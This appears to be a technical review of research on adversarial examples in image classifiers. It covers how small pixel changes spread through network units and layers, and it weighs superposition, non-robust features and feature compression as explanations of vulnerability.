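Xu and colleagues altered a picture of a Japanese spaniel so that the network classified it as a bullfrog. The changes on the dog's face mainly suppressed "Japanese spaniel", while the changes that promoted "bullfrog" lay where the network found evidence for that class. When the researchers chose other targets for the same picture, the promoting changes adapted to the new target. In pictures of bald eagles attacked towards "hen", the changes on the region that identified the eagle suppressed "bald eagle" and promoted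 "hen" about equally. This makes sense because both are birds, so the same part of the picture can supply evidence for either class.

An attack that only suppresses evidence for the original class can require larger changes to the image. In one picture, Xu and colleagues changed the network's label from "flatworm" to "knot", then repeated the attack using only the pixels that supported "flatworm". The largest change in any square rose from 0.25 to 1.2.

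The split covers only two classes, but an attack can also affect others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes an attack from "truck" to "car" that also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship".

### Whether "the bed detector fired" is an explanation

In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) made 500,000 altered pictures, ten for each picture in ImageNet's validation set. They computed each one to fool AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together. The targets were the ten classes to which these networks gave the lowest probabilities. For every unit, they collected the 1% of original pictures and the 1% of altered pictures that activated it most.

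One late unit in VGG-16 responded to bird heads in the original pictures. The altered pictures that activated it most showed all sorts of objects, most of which the network now classified as birds. The unit didn't respond to altered pictures of real birds.

Other units that responded to a narrow group of classes behaved similarly. The altered pictures that activated them most tended to have one of those classes as their target, but not to show the content the units normally detect. For units that responded to many classes, such as colour and texture detectors, activations matched the pictures' actual content more closely.

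Dong and colleagues conclude that units don't truly detect objects or their parts, but respond only to patches that usually go with certain classes. Their measurements agree with those of Bau and colleagues, whose bed unit also responded where there was no bed. The two groups disagree about what the unit can be called, given its behaviour on ordinary pictures.

"The bed detector fired" explains at most why the network would favour the label "bedroom". Later layers use this unit's activation as evidence for "bedroom", so a higher activation should favour that label. The phrase doesn't explain why a ski slope with a nearly invisible change activates the unit. It also suggests that something in the altered picture resembles a bed, which is false for a human viewer. It is more accurate to say that the attack produced a pattern that the unit responds to, and that in ordinary photographs this pattern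 comes mostly from beds.

Dong and colleagues' result looks more general than it is because of their choice of targets. The least likely classes for a picture of a bird are hardly ever other birds, so suppressing the bird-head unit would help nearly every attack on a bird. An attack that changed the predicted class from one kind of bird to another could succeed without suppressing that unit.

They also retrained the three networks on altered pictures, adding a penalty when the last convolutional layer's activations differed between a picture and its altered version. Afterwards, the units responded to similar content in the original and altered pictures. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose from under 1% to between 41% and 46%, and accuracy on the originals fell by 2 to 5 percentage points.

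However, these altered pictures were made by attacking the networks before retraining. A new one-step attack, with changes of up to 5 brightness levels out of 255, reduced all three retrained networks to about 10% accuracy or less. The units may therefore have kept their meaning partly because the old attacks no longer worked on the retrained networks.

### Substituting attacked activations

To find out which changes cause the wrong label, one can put some of them into an otherwise unaltered network. Coppola and Lee (2024) did this in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*. They ran the network on a picture and on its altered version, and saved the first-layer feature maps from both runs. Then they replaced a few of the original picture's maps with the corresponding maps from the altered picture, and ran the rest of the network on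 the mixture to get a label.

They used Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that depends less on hand-picked settings. It reduced all three of their networks to 0% accuracy on pictures that they had classified correctly. Substituting only some of the units had these effects:

| Pictures | Network | Units in first layer | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 7s | Small network with 4 convolutional layers | 16 | Serious losses only with almost half the units |
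| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 16 | Up to 19% lost with one unit, up to 98% with three |
| Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet | EfficientNetV2 | 32 | More than 50% lost with four units |

Three units can be chosen from 16 in 560 ways. For most of these choices, substituting the units' maps barely affected the CIFAR-10 network, so the choice of units matters a great deal. This evidence is causal because only the substituted maps differed from the ordinary run.

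The results differed for two other attacks, Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump (which uses only the network's outputs). Coppola and Lee had to substitute almost all of the CIFAR-10 network's first-layer units to cause comparable losses. The units' ranking by their effect on the logits was nearly the same as before.

They take this to mean that different attacks affect the internal representations in very different ways. A simpler explanation is that the attacks differ in strength. Auto-PGD raises the loss as far as it can within its limit, while the other two look for small changes that barely cross the boundary. The ten-unit classifier shows why this matters. Suppose an attack lowers units 1 to 6 and raises units 7 to 10 by the same amount, and we substitute the attacked values one unit at a time, starting with the most effective:

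| Change in each unit | Units needed to change the label |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 3 |

The weights are the same in every row, so a small number of sufficient units can mean that the attack went far past the decision boundary, that the network has a few weak points, or both. Comparing the best set of three units with a typical set of three gives better evidence of weak points, because both sets are tested under the same attack.

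Coppola and Lee also found that the more vulnerable units tended to have filters with larger weights, which would amplify any change in the pixels. This finding is correlational, and they call for experiments on more networks.

As with ablation, the later layers may be reacting to unusual input, and the effect of one unit can depend on the state of the others. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that this dependence can hide some important components of the language model GPT-2 and make others look too important. They warn that ranking components one at a time can miss mechanisms that only a search over combinations would find. Coppola and Lee searched all combinations for the two networks with 16 units, and the ranking of single units stayed fairly stable as they substituted more units.

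Coppola and Lee substituted only whole units. Researchers can also substitute directions that involve many units, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains.

Substitution shows which changes are enough to cause an error. To find out which ones an attack needs, one can block them. Xu and colleagues switched off ten units in the last convolutional layer of a 152-layer ResNet, chosen because attacks changed them strongly and because they matched recognisable concepts. They measured accuracy under projected gradient descent on 1,000 pictures:

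| Units switched off | No attack | 10 attack steps | 100 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| Ten random units | 77.0% | 40.5% | 14.3% |
| Ten sensitive units | 75.9% | 60.1% | 33.6% |

The attacks therefore relied partly on these ten units. But with the units off, the longer attack still reduced accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, so it could cause errors without them. If Xu and colleagues computed the attacks on the complete network, an attacker who knew which units were off could probably reduce accuracy further.

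### From many small changes to a few large ones

It may seem contradictory that an attack consists of many tiny changes in the pixels and also of large changes in a few important units. The two descriptions fit together because coordinated changes add up in every layer, just as they do in the final one. A 3×3 filter that reads 64 feature maps sums 576 products. Suppose that all its weights have a size of 0.05, and that an attack changes each input by 0.01. If every change has the sign that raises the output, the output rises by

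576 · 0.05 · 0.01 ≈ 0.29

or 29 times the change in any one input.

An attacker can't arrange this for every unit at once, since the same inputs feed all the filters of the next layer and a sign that suits one filter is often wrong for another. The most important signs are those that reduce the margin. This is probably why the units important to the two classes stand out, while many others receive changes that largely cancel.

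Even the three first-layer units that broke the CIFAR-10 network fit this account. In a standard ResNet-20, each unit's feature map has 32·32 = 1,024 positions, so three maps contain 3,072 numbers, as many as the input image. Changing three units therefore still means making thousands of separate changes.

The pixel changes also don't have to cover the whole picture. When Xu and colleagues restricted the Carlini–Wagner attack on a 101-layer ResNet to the most influential squares of the image, the average number of altered pixel values fell by more than 90%, from 268,117 to a still large 21,103. The attack still succeeded every time, and the Euclidean length of the change rose only from 0.697 to 0.727.

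Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured how the change grows from layer to layer. They used two ResNets and two VGG networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which gives 12 combinations. For layer k, they computed

d_k = (squared length of the change in layer k) / (number of values in layer k)

A_k = d_(k+1) / d_k

An A_k of 7 means the typical change per value becomes √7 ≈ 2.6 times as large in one step. The limit on growth for each step was based on harmless alterations such as crops, flips and random noise. Attacked pictures exceeded the limit at one or more steps 87.5% of the time, compared with 3.6% for harmlessly altered pictures. On average, the largest A_k made up 70% of the sum of all the A_k values. Four steps with growth factors of 1, 1, 7 and 1 would give the same share.

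The change therefore grows unevenly, and much of the growth happens in a single step. The contrast with harmless alterations is less impressive than it looks, because the limit was set using those alterations, so few of them could exceed it. A flipped picture also starts out different from the original in most of its pixels, so the difference has less room to grow than one that starts out invisible. Yun and colleagues say the pattern depends on the setting, and some pictures altered by Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack stayed within the limit at every step. The measurements are also correlational, because nobody blocked the growth at the critical step to see whether the label recovered.

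In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) traced routes for attacked pictures through VGG-16, from each pixel forward through the filters to every unit, keeping only the routes that ReLU and pooling left open. For each of the 5,696 feature maps in 18 layers, they recorded the share of the picture whose strongest routes led there.

In an example from Lyu and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method turned a CIFAR-10 picture of a deer into "airplane". Layer by layer, the altered picture's main routes moved away from those of the original deer and towards those of a real aeroplane. But when they compared all 5,696 numbers over 400 such groups of pictures, the altered pictures were further from real pictures of the target class than the originals were. The network can therefore label an altered deer "airplane" without processing it like an ordinary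 aeroplane.

The method is rough because it adds 1 to every filter weight before tracing the routes. Most trained weights are much smaller than 1, so the result probably depends more on which routes are open than on how strongly they carry a signal. The method is also purely correlational.

Dong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, their altered pictures were on average 27% closer to the target class than pictures of the original class normally are, and 26% further from the original class than its members normally are from one another. Both results can be true, because Dong and colleagues looked only at the last convolutional layer, where an attack has had the most opportunity to act, while Lyu and colleagues combined all the layers.

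A program might recognise attacked pictures if they leave unusual traces inside the network. *NeuroTrace* (2026) records how signals pass from layer to layer as a graph, and reports that detectors trained on some attacks also recognise others. Yun and colleagues built a detector and tested it against attacks designed to evade it. With the detector set to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary pictures, the attacks changed the label and escaped detection for 77% to 79% of the CIFAR-10 pictures that the network had classified correctly. Standard attacks commonly leave the traces this detector looks for, but an attack can succeed without them.

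## Whether overlapping features cause adversarial vulnerability

An attack succeeds when many small changes to the pixels add up to a large change in the margin between two classes. But why do trained networks have directions in which such small changes have such a large effect? One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested this link in 2022, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

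1. A trained network represents more features than its layers have dimensions.
2. Some feature directions therefore overlap, so activating one feature changes the readings of others.
3. A natural image activates few features at once, which keeps this interference small.
4. With a small change to the image, an adversary can activate a combination of features that natural images never produce, and the interference becomes large enough to change the label.

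If every step holds, overlapping features can cause adversarial examples. It doesn't follow that they cause most of them.

### Checking the steps

It is hard to know how many features a network represents. ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 final units, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, so its class vectors can't all be at right angles. Many other classifiers have more final units than classes. ResNet-50 has 2,048 for the same 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10 networks typically have hundreds for ten. For these networks, the argument that overlap causes vulnerability has to rely on features inside the network, which nobody has fully listed. The sparse autoencoder results from InceptionV1 make it plausible that features outnumber units, but they don't show by how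 much.

With more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, but it isn't always harmful, because ReLU can remove negative interference.

Stevinson and colleagues assume that interference stays small on natural images, as do Gorton and Lewis (2025) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, but neither paper measures it. Using a sparse autoencoder, Gorton and Lewis found about 126 active features in the last stage of a ResNet-18 on ordinary images. If these features were equally strong and had random directions in 512 dimensions, the typical interference in one reading would be roughly √(126/512) ≈ 0.5, or half the strength of a feature, which isn't small. The true figure may be much lower, because many of the 126 features are probably weak and a trained network can reduce interference by using orthogonal directions for features that often occur together.

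Like other adversarial attacks, this one adds up many small effects. Suppose that 1,000 features each overlap with a "dog" feature by 0.02, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.05. Each feature adds only 0.001 to the reading for "dog", but together they add 1. If the effects had random signs, they would typically change the reading by only about 0.03. It is uncertain whether a small change to the pixels can raise all those features together. In the toy models below it can, because each input number is a feature.

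### The best attack on a compressed layer

Stevinson and colleagues invented a task in which the features are known. Each input is a list of pieces of evidence, with the same number of pieces for each class, and the correct class is the one whose pieces have the largest sum. The network squeezes the input x into a short vector h with fewer dimensions than there are classes, and computes the logits from that:

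h = W_e x

z_c = w_c · h

Each column v_i of the matrix W_e is the direction in which input i moves h. After an attack, one can recover the correct class by adding up the evidence. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct class.

A change δ to the input moves h by W_e δ. The margin of a target class t over the original class s therefore changes by

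(w_t − w_s) · W_e δ = δ · W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

Among all changes with the same Euclidean length, a dot product is largest when the two vectors point the same way. The best attack is therefore

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

and each input changes in proportion to v_i · (w_t − w_s).

An attacker who could set h directly would move it along w_t − w_s whether or not any features overlapped. Overlap matters because it lets inputs unrelated to either class affect the margin between them. Suppose evidence for cat, dog and truck shares two dimensions, with directions (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71), and each class vector equals the direction of its evidence. An input contains 1 unit of evidence for cat, 0.6 for dog and none for truck.

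| | Evidence for cat, dog, truck | Logits for cat, dog, truck |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0.6, 0 | 1, 0.6, −0.28 |
| Truck evidence added | 1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.79, 0.81, 0.02 |
| Best attack towards dog | 0.89, 0.71, 0.16 | 0.78, 0.82, 0.03 |

Adding a little evidence for a truck changes the answer from "cat" to "dog", although the input still contains far more evidence for a cat. The best attack has a length of 0.22. If each of the three classes had its own dimension, the logits would equal the evidence, and the attacker would have to move the input by at least 0.28. The input would then contain as much evidence for a dog as for a cat, so "dog" would no longer be a mistake.

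The arrangement of the directions matters as well as the amount of compression. If truck's direction were (0.71, 0.71), truck evidence would raise the cat and dog logits equally and leave the margin between them unchanged, even though three classes would still share two dimensions.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the changes that projected gradient descent found. The cosine between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random directions scored 0. We should expect a close match with or without superposition, because W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s) is the gradient of the margin, and projected gradient descent follows the gradient of the loss, which is nearly the same when one wrong class is the main rival. For the 90-class network, the cosine was 0.79 for an attack that estimates slopes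 by trial changes and 0.55 for one based on random search.

The experiments that varied the compression are much better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no successful attack. With fewer dimensions, accuracy under attack fell steeply:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
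| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes can't be the explanation, although moving right along a row also adds classes, which itself makes the task harder. A network with eight classes in two dimensions kept only 11.1% accuracy, while one with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2%. In another experiment, the researchers forced one class vector to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then didn't change that class's inputs.

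### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the logits. For each successful attack, they compared two lists with one number per class. The first, w_c · (w_t − w_s), depends only on the class vectors. The second, ∇z_c · δ, is how much the pixel change δ pushes the logit of class c. They left out the original and target classes, since any successful attack lowers the original class's logit relative to the target's.

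The truck that became a car while "horse" fell and "ship" rose is one of their examples. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two lists was 0.89 with the narrowest bottleneck and 0.16 with the widest. The appendix repeats the test with ResNet-50, a convolutional network:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Mean overlap of class vectors (transformer) | Correlation (transformer) | Correlation (ResNet-50) |
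|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The ResNet-50 correctly classified between 94.5% and 97.2% of unaltered pictures at every width, so poor accuracy in the narrow networks doesn't explain its trend. Stevinson and colleagues also used ResNet-50 for STL-10, a dataset with only 5,000 labelled pictures, where the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.18. The pattern is weaker on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The narrowest bottleneck there gave a correlation of 0.61 in the transformer and 0.38 in ResNet-50.

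Much of this trend follows from algebra. Any change to the picture affects the logits only through the bottleneck, so the change in logit c is w_c · Δh. With two dimensions, the two numbers in Δh determine how all ten logits change, and a successful attack has to move h more or less from the original class towards the target. The two lists therefore can't differ much, though they can with ten dimensions. The correlation shows that an attack's side effects depend on how the class vectors are arranged, but it doesn't show that the arrangement made the network vulnerable.

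Accuracy under attack is more relevant to that question. Stevinson and colleagues report it for the CIFAR-10 transformers, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value:

| Dimensions for ten classes | No attack | Under attack | Blur, noise and other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

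They present these figures as evidence that the narrow networks aren't fragile merely because they have less capacity. If lower capacity were the only reason, resistance to attacks should have improved with width, as resistance to corruptions did. But the same figures also weaken the case for superposition as the main cause. The overlap between class vectors fell to a fifth of its original size, yet accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. As a share of accuracy without an attack, it fell from 20% to 15%.

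The hypothesis could still be right, because the bottleneck only controls overlap in the last layer and the harmful overlap may be in earlier layers. The interference measured between class vectors would then not be the interference that causes most of the vulnerability.

Stevinson and colleagues found a similar correlation in networks without a built-in bottleneck when they penalised large weights during training. As the penalty increased, the number of dimensions carrying 95% of the variation in the final activation vectors fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The algebra applies here too, since six dimensions leave the ten logits less freedom than 29 do.

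### Changing superposition and robustness separately

Gorton and Lewis used a different toy network, which squeezes 100 features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Their attack changes the input by 10% of the average input length, in the direction that most increases the reconstruction error.

Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was present in the training data, from 10% to 100% of the time across 30 networks. Overlap does less harm when features are usually absent, so a network trained on such data represents more features than one trained on data where every feature is always present. Networks with more features per hidden unit were generally more vulnerable, and the correlation was about 0.99 for the kind of attack that Elhage and colleagues had used.

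But vulnerability dipped when each feature was paired with another that pointed in the opposite direction. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip. It may occur because each feature then interferes with only one other, and the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it.

Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs used to test the attacks, so superposition isn't the only thing that varies between these networks. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the effect they found, since sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active to transmit the attack. Their second experiment avoids the problem by comparing networks trained on the same kind of data with and without adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks represented fewer features, and in the pair shown in detail, the average overlap was about half as large. Many were also more robust than would be expected from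 their amount of superposition, which again suggests that the arrangement of the features matters.

In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because they had no way to change superposition directly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 networks that had been trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. With the same number of features active at a time, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis read this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training removes detail, so the activations vary along fewer dimensions, which makes them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

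They also counted active features in a ResNet-18 under attack. In its last stage, projected gradient descent raised the average count from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, raised it only to 128. If this attack also changed most of the predicted labels, as it usually does in undefended networks, then an attack can succeed without activating many extra features.

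Attacked pictures also differ from the autoencoder's training data, so some of the extra features could be artefacts. An exploratory test by Stevinson and colleagues suggests that autoencoders still capture what misleads the network. They replaced an attacked vision transformer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, one layer at a time. In three of the four layers tested, accuracy stayed at 2% or less.

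### What adversarial training does to features

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, looked for the mechanism in Gorton and Lewis's toy network. Adversarial training made the network shrink the directions of more of its 100 features almost to zero. With fewer features left, there was less overlap.

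To find out which features the adversarially trained network dropped, Elimadi built data with thirty "robust" features of amplitude 6.0 and seventy "non-robust" features of amplitude 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the seventy non-robust features at each of four levels of sparsity. The ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two sparsest levels.

The clean result depends heavily on those amplitudes. When each feature is present 10% of the time, a typical input has about three strong features active and a length of about 9.5. The attack may change the input by a tenth of that length, or roughly 0.95. A weak feature is never larger than 0.2, so the attack is large enough to erase or fake one several times over, and no network could report it reliably. Ignoring a weak feature also adds little error, because its largest possible squared error is 0.04, compared with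 36 for a strong feature. The experiment shows that adversarial training discards features smaller than the attack. Elimadi calls the two kinds of features an approximation and notes that reconstructing numbers is much simpler than classifying images.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and compute each feature's share p_i of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is then

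F = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

and their measure of superposition is F/N, where N is the number of units in the layer. If four features each have a quarter of the activation, F is 4. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, F is about 2.6. In a layer with two units, the measure would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

In toy models with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. In real networks, the count depends on the autoencoder's settings. With a weak sparsity penalty, the count kept growing as the autoencoder got larger, so Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks measured in the same way rather than trusting the absolute numbers.

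In experiments on fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and ResNet-18, adversarial training raised the number of effective features on two-class tasks, in some cases to twice its original value. With ten classes, the number tended to fall, by up to 60%. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units or filters lost features on every task, while those with 512 hidden units or 64 filters gained them even with ten classes.

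In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the late layers had up to four times as many as before. In a network a quarter as wide, the gain in the late layers disappeared. The researchers suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to give some up.

Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 results partly fit this pattern. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the same architecture has much less spare capacity on it than on CIFAR-10. The two teams also measured different quantities, reconstruction error and the number of effective features, and one can change without the other.

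These results refute the claim that a network has to give up features to become robust. They are weaker evidence against the idea that overlap causes vulnerability. F measures how evenly activity is spread over features but doesn't measure the angles between them, so a network could gain features and still have less interference between them. In a wide layer, F could also quadruple and remain below the number of units, and then the extra features wouldn't need to overlap at all. Bereska and colleagues leave open whether overlap causes vulnerability.

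### Non-robust features and transfer

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial vulnerability to the data. On their account, images contain patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can reverse. A network trained only for accuracy will use these non-robust features. An attack that makes the network classify a cat as a dog adds features of a dog that people don't notice.

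The best-known evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" comes from training on wrong labels. Pictures of cats were altered so that a network classified them as dogs, then labelled "dog", and the same was done for other classes. A new network trained on these pictures classified ordinary pictures correctly, although nearly all its training labels looked wrong to a person. The alterations must therefore contain something useful for recognising real dogs.

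Gorton and Lewis reply that superposition predicts this as well. An attack activates a mixture of genuine, useful features that interfere with "dog", so a new network can learn from them. This works only if the new network arranges its features in much the same way. If evidence of a truck pushed one network towards "dog" and another towards "bird", the second network would learn nothing useful about dogs from attacks on the first.

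The same condition decides whether attacks transfer, meaning that a change made to fool one network also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues had found that many did, even between networks trained on different halves of the data. Ilyas and colleagues' account explains this easily, because networks trained on similar pictures learn the same non-robust features. Stevinson and colleagues offer an explanation based on geometry. Rotating all of a network's feature directions and class vectors by the same matrix Q leaves the best attack unchanged:

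(QW_e)ᵀ(Qw_t − Qw_s) = W_eᵀQᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The last step holds because QᵀQ is the identity for any rotation Q. So the same attacks work best on two networks if the angles between their features are the same, even if no unit in one network resembles a unit in the other.

To test this, they varied which classes' evidence occurred together in the toy task. Features that often occur together end up arranged so that they interfere little, so stronger patterns in the data leave less freedom in how to arrange the rest. The researchers trained ten networks from different random starting points on each kind of data and compared all 45 pairs. (The similarity figures below are for six classes in two dimensions.)

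| How evidence for different classes occurs | Similarity of the arrangements | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.18 | 5% |
| In fixed pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| In a ring, with neighbouring classes together | 0.92 | 98% |

The networks in the top row all learned the same task from the same kind of evidence, but attacks still hardly transferred between them. This suggests that, in this setting, networks must both learn the same features and arrange them similarly for attacks to transfer well.

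Real photographs are full of such patterns, and the class vectors of transformers trained from different starting points on CIFAR-10 were indeed similar, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 depending on the bottleneck. But Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer only in the toy task, so we don't know how much of the transfer between image classifiers this similarity explains. The exception was a transformer first trained on millions of ImageNet pictures, whose CIFAR-10 class vectors were almost evenly spaced, in an order that differed from run to run. Such networks would make a good test, because attacks should transfer less well between them if the arrangement of class vectors governs transfer.

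The two accounts can both be right, because Ilyas and colleagues describe patterns in the pictures, while superposition concerns how a network stores what it has learned. However, Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature's fragility as a property of the pattern itself, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the label.

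### Feature compression

A third explanation is that networks are fragile because they ignore most of the evidence. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2019) observe in *Trust but Verify* that a classifier reduces a large input to a few numbers before it decides. A network for handwritten digits, for example, turns 784 pixel values into ten logits. Two pictures are at least as far apart as their projections onto a smaller space, and usually much further. A change that is small compared with the distance between two pictures can therefore move one picture's projection past the other's.

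*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024; accepted at ICLR 2026) formalizes this as a theorem. In the simplest case, each of d classes has one training example, which is a list of d random numbers from a standard normal distribution. On every example, the network outputs 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

With high probability, any two examples are at least about √(2d) apart. A classifier that picks the nearest example can therefore tolerate any change shorter than half that distance. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, half the distance is about 39.

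A linear network does far worse. Its output for one class must be zero on the d − 1 examples of the other classes, so the weights for that output must be at right angles to all of them, which leaves only one direction in d dimensions. The class's own example has a length of about √d ≈ 55, but its component along this direction is a random number, usually around 1 in size. The network's score for the class depends only on that component. An attacker can cancel it and raise another class's score to 1 with a change whose typical length is about 2, however large d is. The network's tolerance is therefore smaller than the best classifier's by a factor that grows as √d.

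This case is a counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples require superposition. The network has d classes and at least d hidden units, so it has room for every class, but it is still vulnerable to adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attacks in their toy task under the same condition. The results differ because, in their task, the correct class is the one with the largest sum, which a network with enough dimensions can compute exactly. In Gao and colleagues' setting, the network fits every example perfectly using a rule that discards nearly all of what distinguishes the examples.

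The two explanations also suggest opposite remedies. A network should represent fewer features, or have more dimensions to represent them in, if superposition is the problem, but it should use more features if the problem is feature compression. Gao and colleagues argue that an apparently non-robust feature may be part of a robust one, so removing it from the data would be a mistake. They also cite work in which networks trained only on robust features remained fragile under stronger attacks, which counts against the view that non-robust features fully explain the vulnerability.

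The theorem assumes one random example per class, whereas a class of photographs contains thousands of varied pictures. Gao and colleagues extend the theory to some nonlinear networks and to far more data points, and their conference abstract reports a close match with experiments on trained networks, including some for ImageNet. The theorem shows that compression can make a perfectly accurate network fragile, which is a weaker claim than the title's, that compression is the root cause.

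Barsbey and colleagues use "compression" differently, to mean concentrating most of a layer's weight in a few units or directions. This concentration makes networks easier to attack and contributes to universal adversarial examples, which are single changes that work on many pictures. Stevinson and colleagues accept that it makes networks more sensitive, but argue that it doesn't determine which attack succeeds, because layers with equally few dimensions can arrange their features differently.

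### From a sufficient cause to the main cause

In the toy models, superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability. Compressing the network made attacks succeed on a task where none had succeeded without compression. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient, and say they haven't shown it to be necessary.

Overlapping features clearly aren't necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Gao and colleagues' example shows this, and so does a linear classifier for 3s and 7s that Goodfellow and colleagues fooled almost every time, since it has no hidden layer in which features could be superposed.

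Nobody has done the experiment needed to show that superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability in convolutional networks. It would involve training networks that differ in how much their features overlap but are otherwise as similar as possible, including in accuracy, and measuring how much more an attacker has to change the input when the features overlap less. Bereska and colleagues suggest using activation functions designed to discourage superposition. The closest existing experiment is the one with the bottleneck in the transformers, where much less overlap in the last layer barely changed accuracy under attack.

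Results from ordinary CIFAR-10 networks also suggest that overlap between class vectors isn't the main problem. These networks have ten classes and hundreds of final units, so their class vectors don't have to overlap, yet the ordinarily trained convolutional network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 0%. If superposition causes this vulnerability, it must be superposition of features in the earlier layers, where the evidence so far consists of autoencoder errors and feature counts.

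Even the right experiment could be hard to interpret, because an attacker uses whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input. Suppose a network can be fooled with a change of 1.0 through overlapping features and with a change of 1.1 through non-robust features in the data. Removing all the overlap would then make the network only 10% harder to attack, even though all the smallest successful attacks had relied on overlap.
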